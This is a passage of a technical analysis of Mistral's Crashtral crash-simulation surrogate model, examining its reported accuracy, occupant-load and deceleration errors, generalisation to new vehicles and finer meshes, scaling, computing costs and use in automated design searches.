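| Smallest in pre-training | 0.7 million | 5,500 | 30 million |
| Largest in pre-training | 2.7 million | 21,000 | 440 million |
| Typical today (Siemens) | 7 million | 55,000 | 3 billion |
| Production mesh (Mistral) | 20 million | 156,000 | 24 billion |
| Expected by 2030 (Siemens) | 26 million | 203,000 | 41 billion |

"A few thousand" tokens is right for the smallest meshes in pre-training. A mesh of 20 million elements needs either more than 150,000 tokens or much larger patches. Razzaq mentions no rule for changing the limit on fine meshes, so it is unclear from the published descriptions which of these happens.

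The reported 9 seconds per frame is a clue, because it falls between two estimates of how long attention would take in a typical transformer. Attention takes about 4*n*²*Ld* arithmetic operations for *n* tokens, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is now the total number of features in each token. A typical transformer of the M model's size might have 28 layers and 1,024 features, which gives about 2.8 million billion operations for 156,000 tokens. An H200 can do at most about one million billion operations per second and often does around half that, so attention would take about 6 seconds. For a typical transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, it would take about 12 seconds.

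With only 10,000 tokens, attention would take a few hundredths of a second, so something else would have to account for nearly all of the 9 seconds. The cause could be slow code or the work on 20 million individual nodes, but the timing fits best if Mistral kept the 128-element limit and accepted many more tokens.

The choice affects accuracy as well as speed. The elements of a 20-million-node mesh are a little over 2 mm long, about 4.5 times shorter than the Silverado's, so a patch of 100 of them is about 2 cm across, compared with 10 cm on the coarser mesh. Smaller patches follow folded metal more closely. The right-angle crease that left an error of 15 mm at the edges of the large patch would leave about 3 mm on the small one, so the node corrections can be smaller.

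However, a model pre-trained on patches 10 centimetres across would then have to work with patches a fifth as wide, and with many times more tokens than for any car in pre-training. If Mistral instead enlarged the patches to about 2,000 elements, each would cover the same area as before and the number of tokens would stay near 10,000, but each token would have to represent 20 times as many elements. Either way, the network's input would differ from its pre-training data, so it needs some fine-tuning.

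## How accurate Crashtral is on a single vehicle

To compare Armadillo with earlier network designs, Mistral trained eight designs on simulated crashes of one pickup truck and tested them on crashes of the same truck that it had left out of training. Armadillo had the lowest error. These results apply to the design, not to the model that carmakers will download, which was trained on eight vehicles.

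### Eight designs, one truck

Schock puts the test at 873 crashes and names Transolver, GeoTransolver, CrashSolver, MGN-T and SMART among the rivals. SMART came second. Razzaq gives the displacement error of both leaders at three sizes:

| Size | Armadillo | SMART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7.80 mm | 9.22 mm | 15% |
| M | 7.33 mm | 8.81 mm | 17% |
| L | 7.11 mm | 8.48 mm | 16% |

The designs all modeled the same truck but used different amounts of computation. Razzaq reports that Armadillo needed less for training, so greater computing power does not explain why it won. It is less clear how much effort Mistral put into tuning the other seven designs. A company usually knows how to tune its own design well, and Mistral probably had to adapt SMART from aerodynamics.

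The gap is probably not due to chance. Even if the error varied by 3 mm from one crash to the next, the average over 873 crashes would be uncertain by only about 0.1 mm. But all of those crashes involve the same truck, and the ranking could be different on a small car.

Model size made little difference to accuracy. The L model has 52 times as many parameters as the S model but only 9 percent less error, and the smallest Armadillo has less error than the largest SMART. Perhaps the crashes of one truck vary too little for a larger network to help much. Some of the remaining error may also be numerical scatter, which no model can predict.

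The 7 mm error is not unusual. Elrefaie and colleagues found that CrashSolver came about as close to the solver on the Yaris crashes in SHIFT-Crash, although the two datasets are not directly comparable.

### Bending error

Razzaq also reports a bending error of 0.71 degrees for Armadillo, 0.92 for CrashSolver and 2.83 for SMART. He does not define it, but a bending error in degrees most likely concerns the angle at which neighbouring elements meet. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are arrows of length 1 that stick straight out of two adjoining elements, the angle between the elements is

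$$\theta = \arccos(n_1 \cdot n_2)$$

and the bending error is the difference between the predicted angle and the solver's, averaged over the mesh.

Angle error picks up faults that displacement error misses. If two flat elements, each 10 mm wide, share an edge and that edge is lifted by 0.25 mm, the angle between them changes by about 2.8 degrees, which is SMART's average error. A lift of 0.06 mm is enough to produce Armadillo's 0.71 degrees. Both distances can be tiny compared with a displacement error of 7 or 8 mm because neighbouring nodes usually share most of their error, so a whole panel ends up slightly in the wrong place but keeps its shape.

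SMART is second best at placing nodes, but its bending error is four times Armadillo's. Most panels of a pickup hardly bend in a frontal crash, so SMART's average error of 2.83 degrees probably means that it predicts faint ripples in sheets that should be smooth. Its decoder computes the result point by point, while Armadillo moves whole patches and then makes small corrections. CrashSolver, which also builds the car's structure into the network, comes much closer to Armadillo's bending error.

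### How good is 7 millimetres?

Mistral's claim of "millimeter-scale accuracy" is fair for the average node on a familiar vehicle. In NHTSA's test, the Nissan Frontier, also a pickup, shortened by up to 545 mm, and the 7.11 mm error is 1.3 percent of that. The error is also smaller than the width of a typical element in the public vehicle models.

However, an average over all nodes includes the cabin, the load bed and the rear axle, which mostly travel forward in one piece and are easy to predict. If four fifths of the nodes were off by 2 mm and the remaining fifth, in the crumple zone, were off by 27 mm, the average would still be 7 mm. An engineer choosing between two rail designs would be looking at the crumple zone, where the error would be 27 mm.

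Averaging over time can hide errors too. Errors are small before the bumper folds because the car has barely deformed, so early moments pull the average down. In the side-impact study from SEAT and IDIADA, the best model's error at the end of the crash was almost twice its average. Neither Razzaq nor Schock says which moments Mistral's average covers.

How much a given error matters also depends on the size of the quantity being predicted. In the Renault crash used to study scatter, the footwell moved about 50 mm into the cabin, and an error of 7 mm would be 14 percent of that. The real error in intrusion could be smaller, because intrusion is the distance between two places in the car and an error common to both cancels out. It could also be larger if the footwell is harder to predict than the average node. Mistral would have to publish errors for specific places, such as the footwell and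 the steering column, to show which is true.

### The occupant load criterion

An abrupt stop can injure the people inside a car even if the cabin keeps its shape. Crashtral's training data has no injury figures for crash dummies, so Mistral used measures calculated from the car's motion alone. The most informative is the occupant load criterion (OLC), which estimates how sharply a belted occupant decelerates.

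Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Injury Calculation* (2026), the rulebook of the European car safety rating programme, gives the procedure. It imagines an occupant with an ideal seat belt:

1. The car hits the barrier and slows down, but the belt is slack. The occupant keeps moving at the original speed until he is 65 mm further forward relative to the car.
2. The belt then slows him at a constant rate. He moves another 235 mm forward relative to the car and reaches the car's speed exactly at the end of that distance.
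3. That constant deceleration is the OLC, expressed in g, the acceleration of gravity.

With *V*₀ as the impact speed, *V*(*t*) as the car's speed and *a* as the unknown deceleration, the conditions are

$$\int_0^{t_1}\big(V_0 - V(t)\big)\,dt = 0.065\ \text{m}$$

$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\big(V_0 - a(t-t_1) - V(t)\big)\,dt = 0.235\ \text{m}$$

$$V_0 - a(t_2 - t_1) = V(t_2)$$

The belt tightens at time *t*₁, and the occupant reaches the car's speed at *t*₂. Three equations determine the unknowns *t*₁, *t*₂ and *a*.

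Suppose a car travelling at 56.3 km/h stops at a steady 23 g, which takes 545 mm and 70 milliseconds. The occupant has 845 mm in which to stop, made up of 545 mm of crumpling and 300 mm of space inside the car. He covers the first 376 mm at full speed because the belt doesn't tighten until 24 milliseconds into the crash. Stopping in the remaining 469 mm takes a deceleration of 26.6 g, which is higher than the car's because he starts slowing later.

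The result is realistic. *A Physics-Based Fast-Running Surrogate Model for Crash Pulse Prediction*, by Wimmer, Zehbe and Schories, reports an OLC of 25.4 g for a finite element simulation of a Honda Accord hitting a rigid barrier head-on at 56 km/h.

### Velocity change and peak deceleration

Schock reports errors for two other measures. One is Δ*V*, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the impact. It is slightly larger than the impact speed because the vehicle bounces back. A truck that arrives at 56.3 km/h and rebounds at 6 km/h has a Δ*V* of 62.3 km/h.

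Schock does not define the 5-millisecond peak deceleration. It is probably the highest average deceleration over any 5 milliseconds of the crash:

$$a_{\text{peak}} = \max_t \frac{V(t) - V(t + 5\ \text{ms})}{5\ \text{ms}}$$

| Measure | Armadillo's error | SMART's error |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity change | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration (5 ms) | 5.65% | 7.37% |

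The velocity change is the easiest quantity to predict because the truck always arrives at the same speed and always stops, so only the rebound varies. Predicting 62.3 km/h for every design would be off by just 1.6 percent for a truck that rebounded 1 km/h faster than that prediction assumes.

For an OLC of about 25 g, Armadillo's error is 0.18 g and SMART's is 0.21 g. An engineer could use either to rank two designs whose OLCs differ by 1 g, but not by 0.1 g. Armadillo's smaller error is more useful for peak deceleration. If the peak is 40 g, Armadillo is off by 2.3 g on average and SMART by 2.9 g.

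### Why deceleration is harder than position

Crashtral predicts positions, so an engineer has to calculate speed and deceleration from how the positions change over time. This magnifies small errors. Suppose the predicted position of the cabin wobbles around the correct one by *A* = 1 mm, *f* = 50 times a second. The position error is *A* sin(2π*ft*), and differentiating it twice gives a largest acceleration error of

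$$(2\pi f)^2 A = (314\ \text{s}^{-1})^2 \times 0.001\ \text{m} \approx 99\ \text{m/s}^2 \approx 10\,g$$

Nobody would notice a 1 mm wobble in a picture of the wreck, but the 10 g error it causes is over 40 percent of the average deceleration in the example above. At 100 wobbles a second, the error would be 40 g. A constant position error of 1 mm causes no acceleration error. This is why Nabian and colleagues could predict displacement at the toe pans well but acceleration poorly.

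Averaging over time reduces the error because the wobble pushes the acceleration up and then down again. The average acceleration error over a period *τ* is the change in the speed error during that period divided by *τ*. In this example the speed error never exceeds 0.31 m/s in either direction, so the maximum average acceleration error is smaller over longer periods. It can be up to 9 g over 5 milliseconds (a quarter of one wobble), 6.4 g over 10 milliseconds and 1.3 g over 50 milliseconds.

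The OLC is even less sensitive. The first two equations contain the car's speed only as an integral, the distance travelled, so they depend on where the car is when the belt tightens and when the occupant reaches the car's speed. In the worked example, the 1 mm wobble changes the OLC by at most about 0.2 g.

The errors in the table follow the same pattern. They are smallest for velocity change, which covers the whole impact, and about eight times larger for the 5-millisecond peak than for the OLC. An engineer can therefore trust Armadillo's estimate of a crash's overall severity more than its estimate of the worst moment. Its estimates of spikes shorter than 5 milliseconds are even less reliable, and Mistral could not have checked them if it saved positions only at the intervals Faisal gives for stress.

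### The 0.56 g result

Razzaq reports another OLC result, a mean error of 0.56 g on 128 held-out crashes, with an R² of 0.96. At an OLC of 25 g that is 2.2 percent, three times the 0.70 percent from the pickup test, so the two results must come from different tests. Razzaq does not say which model or which vehicles the 128 crashes involved, but the R² offers a clue. It compares the squared errors with the spread of the correct values:

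$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - y_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is the solver's OLC for crash *k*, *ŷ<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted OLC, and *ȳ* is the average of the solver's values. An R² of 0.96 means that the root-mean-square error is a fifth of the standard deviation of the solver's values. The root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the mean error of 0.56 g, so the standard deviation must be at least 2.8 g.

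That is a lot for versions of one truck that all hit the same wall at the same speed, so the 128 crashes probably cover several vehicles, and the model is probably the generalist trained on all eight. The total would fit 16 crashes of each vehicle.

If so, much of the spread would come from differences between vehicles, which would raise the R². An engineer at a carmaker compares versions of one vehicle. If those versions had a standard deviation of 1 g, the same errors would give an R² of 0.69 at best.

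Wimmer and colleagues' much simpler model is a useful comparison. It represents the Honda Accord as a handful of rigid blocks joined by springs that can crumple, and they adjusted the springs to match 96 finite element simulations. The mean OLC error was 0.88 g over all 96, but 1.8 g over the results they list for 56 km/h. For the straight head-on impact at that speed, the case closest to Crashtral's, the error was only 0.19 g. They measured these errors on the simulations they had used to adjust the model, which is an easier test than held-out crashes. But their model also covers different speeds, angles and offsets, and a run takes 0.4 seconds on one processor. An engineer who needs only the OLC of an existing car may be better off with a model like this. Crashtral is more useful for deciding which rail or bracket to change, because it also predicts how each one deforms.

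## How Crashtral carries over to new vehicles and finer meshes

Mistral trained Crashtral on eight vehicles to test two hypotheses. The first is that one pre-trained model can generalise across vehicles and levels of mesh detail. The second is that this ability improves with more training data and more parameters, as it did for language models.

Mistral concludes that its results support both hypotheses. They do support a modest version of the first, that pre-training reduces the number of simulations a carmaker has to run for a new vehicle. A model that needs no simulations of the new vehicle is still a long way off.

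### One model against eight

Mistral compared a generalist trained on all eight pre-training vehicles with eight specialists trained on one vehicle each, using the same amount of computing to train both sides. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* that the generalist with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed the specialists. Razzaq adds that the result "depends on scale", so the smaller generalists probably had less of an advantage or none.

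A small generalist may lose because it has to fit eight vehicles into one set of parameters. At the smallest size, it has 29 million parameters for all eight, while the eight specialists have 232 million in total. During training, a change that improves the prediction for a pickup can make the prediction for a small sedan worse, and a small network has little capacity to fit both. A large network has enough, and it can also reuse what the vehicles have in common, such as how a box-section rail folds. Specialists benefit less from extra parameters. On a single truck, going from 29 million parameters to 1.5 billion reduced the error by only 9 percent.

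O'Shei's wording leaves two possible meanings for "equal compute". If the generalist used as much computation as all eight specialists together, it used about as much per vehicle as each specialist did, and its win shows that training on crashes of other vehicles helped. If it used only as much as one specialist, it had an eighth as much per vehicle, and the win would be more impressive.

In either case, the comparison covers vehicles that the generalist had trained on, because a specialist exists only for a vehicle with training data. The comparison shows that a carmaker can replace eight models with one, but not whether that model would be useful for a ninth vehicle.

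### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's error falls as its developers increase the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computation. For the number of parameters *N*, it usually has the form

$$E(N) = E_\infty + a\,N^{-\alpha}$$

*E* is the error, and *a* and *α* are constants fitted to the measurements. *E*<sub>∞</sub> is the error that remains however large the model gets. For a crash model, that would include numerical scatter in the solver. The same form works for data, with the number of simulations in place of *N*. If *E*<sub>∞</sub> is small, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a company can train a few small models and extend the line to estimate a large model's error before paying to train it.

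*Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) proposes a scaling law for AI models of fluid flow that also accounts for the simulations. Ashton was then at NVIDIA and Brandstetter at Emmi AI, and both later worked on Crashtral at Mistral.

For crashes, Mistral reports that Crashtral keeps improving with more data and with larger models, and that the largest version is the most accurate. The errors of the three sizes in the single-truck test allow a rough estimate of how fast it improves with size. Leaving out *E*<sub>∞</sub>, the exponent between the smallest and largest model is

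$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(7.80/7.11)}{\ln(1500/29)} \approx 0.023$$

With this exponent, ten times as many parameters reduce the error by about 5 percent, and halving the error would take several trillion times as many. The curve also flattens slightly, with the exponent falling from 0.025 for the first step to 0.021 for the second. Three points are too few to establish a scaling law, but they show that enlarging the network is a poor way to improve a model of one truck.

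If the second hypothesis is right, the curve should be steeper for the generalist, which has more to learn. The exponent for eight vehicles is therefore a better test of Mistral's claim than the largest model's top ranking, because that model also ranked first on one truck, where size hardly mattered.

### An unfamiliar pickup

The hardest test used a pickup truck that Mistral had left out of pre-training. Razzaq reports that fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the truck reduced the average error from 106.2 mm to 16.9 mm.

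An error of 106 mm is too large for design work, but most of it could come from mispredicting the crumple distance. A model that gets this distance wrong by 100 mm also misplaces the whole cabin and load bed by 100 mm, even if it predicts their shape perfectly. If a truck crumples by 545 mm and the model predicts 445 mm, the occupant load criterion, assuming steady deceleration, comes out at 30.8 g instead of 26.6 g. Engineers often compare designs that differ by far less.

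This would also help explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. A hundred simulations are plenty for learning that this truck has a softer front than the model predicted, even though they are very few for learning how metal folds. A plot of the zero-shot error along the length of the truck would show whether this explanation is right. A nearly constant error behind the engine would mean the model got the overall stiffness wrong, while an uneven error would mean it predicted folding in the wrong parts.

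The fine-tuned error is still more than twice the 7.11 mm from the single-truck test. The comparison is rough because the two tests probably involve different trucks, but it suggests that a carmaker with thousands of simulations of one vehicle can get a much more accurate model than it could with 100.

### 44 simulations or 108

A network with no pre-training would also improve with 100 simulations, so the fall from 106.2 to 16.9 mm does not by itself show that pre-training helped. To test whether it did, Mistral compared how many simulations of an unfamiliar truck Crashtral and a single-vehicle model needed to reach the same accuracy. Schock and Faisal both report that Crashtral needed 44 and the single-vehicle model 108, so Crashtral needed 59 percent fewer.

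Neither gives the target accuracy or the name of the truck. If it is the pickup from the zero-shot test, and the target is an average displacement error, the target must be looser than 16.9 mm, because Crashtral reached it with 44 simulations and needed 100 to get to 16.9 mm. Suppose the error falls with the square root of the number of simulations *n*. Then the error at 44 was

$$16.9\ \text{mm} \times \sqrt{100/44} \approx 25\ \text{mm}$$

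If the error fell more slowly, in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.3</sup>, it was about 22 mm. The single-vehicle model needed 108 simulations to reach that level, so with 100 its error was probably slightly above 22 to 25 mm, while Crashtral's was 16.9 mm. On these assumptions, pre-training reduced the error by between a fifth and a third for the same number of simulations, which is useful but a smaller gain than the zero-shot figure might suggest.

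The size of the saving also depends on the error target Mistral chose. Pre-training helps most when new data is scarce. With several thousand simulations of the truck, the single-vehicle model might match the pre-trained one, and at a target of 8 mm the numbers of simulations the two models need could be much closer. Checking this would require each model's full curve of error against number of simulations, because a single pair of numbers covers only one target.

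The comparison also depends on how the single-vehicle model was trained, which is unclear. Faisal calls it a "single-vehicle baseline", which sounds like a network trained from scratch on the new truck. Schock calls it the best single-vehicle model, which could mean that Mistral took several models, each trained on one other vehicle, fine-tuned each on the truck and reported the best. If so, the baseline was pre-trained too, and the gap between 44 and 108 simulations measures only the benefit of pre-training on eight vehicles instead of one. Training from scratch would then probably take more than 108 simulations.

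PhysicsX, a British company that develops its own physics models, made a similar comparison for airflow around cars. Its *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* reports that fine-tuning a pre-trained model took about 80 percent less data than training from scratch. The advantage grew as the designs became more varied, because models trained from scratch needed more simulations to stay accurate while the fine-tuned model needed roughly the same number. If crashes behave the same way, 44 against 108 may understate the benefit for a carmaker that wants to explore very different front ends, and overstate it for one that only varies a few sheet thicknesses.

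### Meshes ten times finer

Mistral also fine-tuned Crashtral on meshes ten times finer than those in pre-training. Faisal reports a relative error of about 3 percent, with 18 times fewer simulations than training from scratch. According to O'Shei, the comparison covered plastic strain as well as displacement.

"Ten times finer" almost certainly means ten times as many nodes. The pre-training meshes have 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes, so the finer meshes would have 7 to 27 million. Faisal describes the finer meshes as close to industrial detail. If the element edges were ten times shorter, the meshes would have a hundred times as many nodes, or 70 to 270 million. Even the smallest would exceed the 60 million nodes that Razzaq reports for four H200 chips.

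The 3 percent error is most likely relative to how far the nodes moved. For a node that moves 500 mm, that is 15 mm. If it were relative to position, a node three metres from the origin could be off by 90 mm, which is too large to count as millimetre-scale accuracy.

Refining the mesh changes the network's input even though the car is the same, and a surrogate can depend on the mesh in ways that its developers did not intend. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), a study of surrogates for stress analysis, gives an example. Within the range of meshes used for training, one transformer's typical prediction had the right overall size to within 2 percent. On a finer mesh, its predictions were almost a fifth too small and had to be multiplied by 1.23 to fit best. The network multiplied its output by the largest load on any node. A finer mesh spreads the same load over more nodes, so the load on each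 one shrinks roughly with the square of the element size, although the object bends just as far.

Crashtral may not share that fault, but its patches would also look different on a fine mesh. The correct answer changes too, because short elements can form tight folds that long ones cannot. For the Yaris, Elrefaie and colleagues got a higher peak force from the coarse mesh than from the detailed one. A model that had learned only to reproduce coarse simulations would repeat their errors on the fine mesh until fine-tuning corrected them.

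The saving is valuable because simulations on fine meshes take so much computation. With ten times as many nodes and correspondingly shorter time steps, each simulation takes about 32 times as much work, or roughly 6,900 core-hours instead of Mistral's average of 218. If training from scratch took 180 of these simulations and fine-tuning took 10, a carmaker would save about 1.2 million core-hours on one vehicle. The counts of 180 and 10 are made up, since Faisal reports only their ratio.

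The saving is 18-fold here but only about 2.5-fold for the unfamiliar truck. The difference may come from different targets, but Mistral may also have used finer meshes of vehicles that were already in the pre-training set. Crashtral would then have already been trained on the car's layout and had to adjust only to the mesh. Carmakers usually face a harder case, with a new vehicle, a fine mesh and often a different solver all at once. It would be a mistake to multiply the two savings, or to expect the larger one for a new car.

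### Are eight vehicles enough?

Pre-training on 39,824 crashes sounds like a lot of experience, but they come from only eight vehicles, or about 5,000 versions of each. For learning about vehicles in general, the smaller number matters more. A simple average shows why. Suppose an engineer estimates how far the typical vehicle crumples from *K* vehicles with *n* crashes each. If the crumple distance has a standard deviation of *τ* between vehicles and *σ* between versions of one vehicle, the typical error of the estimate is

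$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}}$$

With *τ* = 50 mm, *σ* = 20 mm, and eight vehicles with 5,000 crashes each, the error is 17.7 mm. Simulating ten times as many crashes of the same eight vehicles leaves it at 17.7 mm. Using sixteen vehicles with 2,500 crashes each keeps the original total number of simulations and reduces the error to 12.5 mm.

A neural network does more than average its examples. Crashtral's eight cars each contain hundreds of parts, which gives it thousands of different rails, brackets and panels that all bend according to the same physics. It could learn a great deal about folding metal from them, but it has only eight examples of how a whole vehicle fits together, such as where the engine sits and how the rails carry load past it. This matches the results for the unfamiliar pickup, where the model was far off at first and improved quickly with a few simulations.

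Evidence from aerodynamics also suggests that eight vehicles are too few. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* describes a dataset of more than 20,000 airflow simulations covering over 250 baseline designs. Using this and public datasets, PhysicsX found that leading neural network architectures still generalised poorly to new vehicles. PhysicsX sells such models, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem, except perhaps to show the value of its own data. Airflow is a different problem from a crash, but crashes involve buckling and sudden contacts, so a crash model probably needs at least as many vehicles.

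Pre-training may also have included a truck similar to the unfamiliar one used in the test, since Mistral's label "Pickup 1" implies that its dataset has at least one more pickup. The Neon, Yaris, Camry and Silverado, which Mistral could have used, all have a combustion engine behind the bumper. An electric car with no engine block there and a heavy battery under the floor would be a harder test. O'Shei raises a similar doubt about unusual crumple zones and new composite materials. Composites can crack and splinter where steel would fold, so training on steel bodies might help very little.

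Mistral's data would allow a better experiment without new simulations. Researchers could pre-train on two, four and eight of the ten vehicles, keep the total number of crashes the same, and test each model zero-shot on the vehicles left out. Repeating this with different vehicles left out would show how quickly the error falls with each additional vehicle, and how much it varies between, say, a pickup and a small car. A carmaker with a new design needs this scaling law for vehicles, because a scaling law for the number of crashes is of little help in predicting the error on a new vehicle.

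### When the training data pays for itself

Mistral spent about 12 million core-hours on simulations so that others could run fewer. For the unfamiliar truck, the saving was 108 − 44 = 64 simulations. At 218 core-hours each, that is about 14,000 core-hours per vehicle, and the number of adaptations needed to recover the 12 million is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{64 \times 218} \approx 860$$

That is far more new vehicles than any one carmaker develops, but carmakers also run much larger simulations. The table repeats the calculation for an assumed 10,000 core-hours per simulation and for 27,000, which a mesh of 20 million nodes might need.

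| Core-hours per simulation | Saved per adaptation | Adaptations to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 218 (Mistral's average) | 14,000 | 860 |
| 10,000 (assumed industrial run) | 640,000 | 19 |
| 27,000 (estimate for 20 million nodes) | 1.7 million | 7 |

Anyone can download the model, so nineteen adaptations are realistic if the saving of 64 simulations holds on industrial meshes. Mistral measured that saving on one truck, at one target accuracy. The result on finer meshes gives some reason to expect a larger saving on industrial ones.

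The calculation leaves out the graphics processors for pre-training and fine-tuning and the researchers' salaries, which may well have cost more than the roughly half a million dollars of computing for the simulations. At an assumed four cents per core-hour, the 14,000 core-hours saved on a simple mesh are worth about 560 dollars, enough for 140 hours on an H200 at 4 dollars an hour. A long fine-tuning run could use that up, although training a model from scratch also takes graphics processor time. In Mistral's favour, the 12 million core-hours include test crashes and the adaptation experiments. Counting only the 39,824 pre-training crashes, which took about 8.7 million core-hours, lowers the break-even point to about 620 adaptations at Mistral's average computing time per crash and 14 at the assumed industrial one.

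A carmaker doesn't have to pay for Crashtral's original training data, because Mistral has already done so and plans to give the weights away. The carmaker therefore saves money on its first vehicle if fine-tuning costs less than the simulations it avoids. The 64 simulations avoided are few next to the roughly 25,000 that TECOSIM estimates for the development of a new car. The time saved may matter more. On 1,000 cores, at 10,000 core-hours per simulation, 44 simulations take 18 days and 108 take 45, so engineers would have a usable model almost four weeks earlier. A carmaker that already has 108 simulations of the car from ordinary development work would save neither simulations nor time, but it could fine-tune Crashtral on all of them and probably get a more accurate model.

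## What carmakers can use it for, and what it does not replace

Crashtral is meant for early development, when engineers are still choosing between many versions of a structure. Mistral suggests that engineers use Crashtral to predict how every version behaves in a crash, run the solver on the most promising ones, and crash prototypes of the few that remain. Dotson reports that Ashton expects this to reduce the number of long simulations before the physical tests.

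In May, Mistral wrote that engineers evaluate "a handful of variants when they should be exploring thousands". In December, it wrote that carmakers already simulate thousands of variants. Both can be true, because a development programme involves hundreds of separate decisions, and engineers run only a few simulations for each.

### A thicker front rail

Suppose engineers have fine-tuned Crashtral on 100 solver runs of a car whose mesh has 7 million nodes, and they are considering making the front rails 1.8 mm thick instead of 1.5 mm. They can change the thickness without changing the mesh and get a prediction of the crash in about a minute.

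If the front now crumples by 500 mm instead of 545 mm, the cabin has more room left, but the car stops more abruptly. With steady deceleration, the occupant load criterion rises from 26.6 g to 28.4 g. The rails are also 20 percent heavier. The engineer might try thickening only the rear half of each rail, so that the front half still folds early in the crash. Testing ten thicknesses each for the front half, the rear half and the crash boxes would mean 1,000 combinations.

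One solver run on this mesh takes about 5,700 core-hours, estimated by scaling up from the public Silverado model. The table compares three ways to choose among the 1,000 designs, with computing time priced at four cents per core-hour.

| Approach | Solver runs | Solver time on 1,000 cores | Solver cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver for every design | 1,000 | 240 days | $230,000 |
| Crashtral first, fine-tuned on existing runs | 10 | 2.4 days | $2,300 |
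| Crashtral first, fine-tuned on 100 new runs | 110 | 26 days | $25,000 |

The predictions add about 17 hours on one graphics processor. Most of the benefit depends on whether the carmaker already has suitable simulations for fine-tuning the model.

The comparison in the first row also favors Crashtral, because no carmaker would simulate all 1,000 designs. An engineer with three thicknesses to set would simulate perhaps 50 combinations and fit a simple curve through the results, which takes 12 days. For one question with three variables, that may work nearly as well as Crashtral. Crashtral has a bigger advantage when there are dozens of variables, or when engineers can reuse the fine-tuned model for the next question.

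Engineers should not choose the ten designs for the solver on Crashtral's predictions alone. Its average error in the occupant load criterion was 0.56 g in one of Mistral's tests, so it could easily rank two designs half a g apart in the wrong order. If 40 designs are that close to the best, the engineers need to simulate more of them or choose among them by weight. They can then check the predicted folding against the solver runs and add those runs to the fine-tuning data. The carmaker still has to build the chosen design into a prototype and crash it into a real wall.

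### Can it save a year?

Brandstetter estimates that crash simulation takes roughly 30 percent of the time between a car's first design and its production. He told the press that development time could fall from three years to two, according to Dotson.

The first figure is not quite enough to produce the second. If a share *p* of a project of length *T* becomes *s* times faster, the new length is

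$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a project takes *T* = 36 months and crash simulation accounts for a share *p* = 0.3 of that time. Making crash simulation ten times faster would cut the project to 26.3 months, and making it instantaneous would cut it to 25.2. Brandstetter's figures are round numbers. If the share were one third, the project could take exactly two years, but only with instantaneous crash simulation.

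Engineers will still need time to build meshes, study results, agree on changes with the people responsible for other parts of the car, and run the solver on the shortlisted designs. If waiting for the solver accounts for half of the 30 percent, Crashtral can save at most 5.4 months. Work that happens in parallel reduces the saving further. For example, if the crash team finishes three months early but the factory tooling is not ready, the car does not go on sale any sooner.

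A faster method could also save time outside the 30 percent. If engineers find a weak rail in the second month instead of the twentieth, they avoid redesigning everything they would have designed around it. Brandstetter may have had such savings in mind. But carmakers used most of the earlier gains in computer speed to run larger simulations, and more of them, and they could do the same with this one. Saving a year looks like the best case, and a few months is more likely.

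### Searching automatically

An engineer doesn't have to choose the variants by hand. A program can propose a design, have Crashtral predict the crash, score the result and use the score to propose a better design. Engineers call this inverse design, because they start from the result they want. For the front rails, the task could be

$$\min_x\; m(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{OLC}(x) \le 27\,g, \quad d(x) \le 50\ \text{mm}$$

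where *x* is the list of thicknesses, *m* the mass of the structure and *d* the distance that the footwell moves into the cabin.

A neural network suits this kind of search because it is fast and because software can calculate how its output changes with each input, much as it does in training. One such calculation shows how slightly thickening each of 300 sheets would affect the score. An engineer would need 300 extra solver runs to get the same information by trial, and small changes in how the sheets fold could hide the effect of each thickness change.

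The danger is that the search also finds the model's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 g, which corresponds to an average error of 0.56 g. The best of the 1,000 predictions will then be about 2.3 g better than the truth, purely by luck. If the designs really do differ, with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the real advantage of a design over the average is typically

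$$\text{real advantage} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times \text{predicted advantage}$$

With *τ* = 1 g and *s* = 0.7 g, a design predicted to be 4 g better than average is only about 2.7 g better in the solver.

This calculation assumes that the errors are equally large everywhere, but they grow as designs move away from the training data, and a search tends to move in that direction. If the network has never been trained on a rail thinner than 1.2 mm and wrongly predicts that a 0.8 mm rail absorbs plenty of energy, the search will favor the 0.8 mm rail because it is also lighter.

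Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping each thickness within the range covered in fine-tuning. They can also fine-tune several copies of the model on different subsets of the simulations and reject designs on which the copies disagree. The most reliable safeguard is to run the solver on the current best design every few rounds and add the result to the training data before continuing.

### What engineers doubt

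An article on the Japanese site Local Model Watch, *Mistralの物理基盤モデル「Crashtral」発表、車両衝突予測を数秒で* (2026), summarises a discussion of the launch on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many commenters were impressed by the model's speed, and some hoped that inverse design would lead to unconventional cars that are both safer and more efficient. However, the model's predictions are least reliable for unconventional cars. The sceptics raised four main doubts.

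Some commenters recalled promising AI demos that never became part of everyday engineering. Carmakers will soon be able to test Crashtral themselves, at very little cost, by running the weights on their own computers and comparing the results with thousands of crashes they have already simulated. This makes a bad model easy to reject, though it doesn't make Crashtral any more likely to do well.

The computing for crash simulations is already fairly cheap, so the better argument for Crashtral is that it saves time. At $230 per run, the 25,000 simulations that TECOSIM estimates for a new car would cost less than $6 million, though licences for commercial solvers add to the price of each run. A single physical test cost Toyota about $30,000. An engineer who waits until the next morning for each result can try about five ideas a week, but could try the next idea at once if the answer came in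 a minute.

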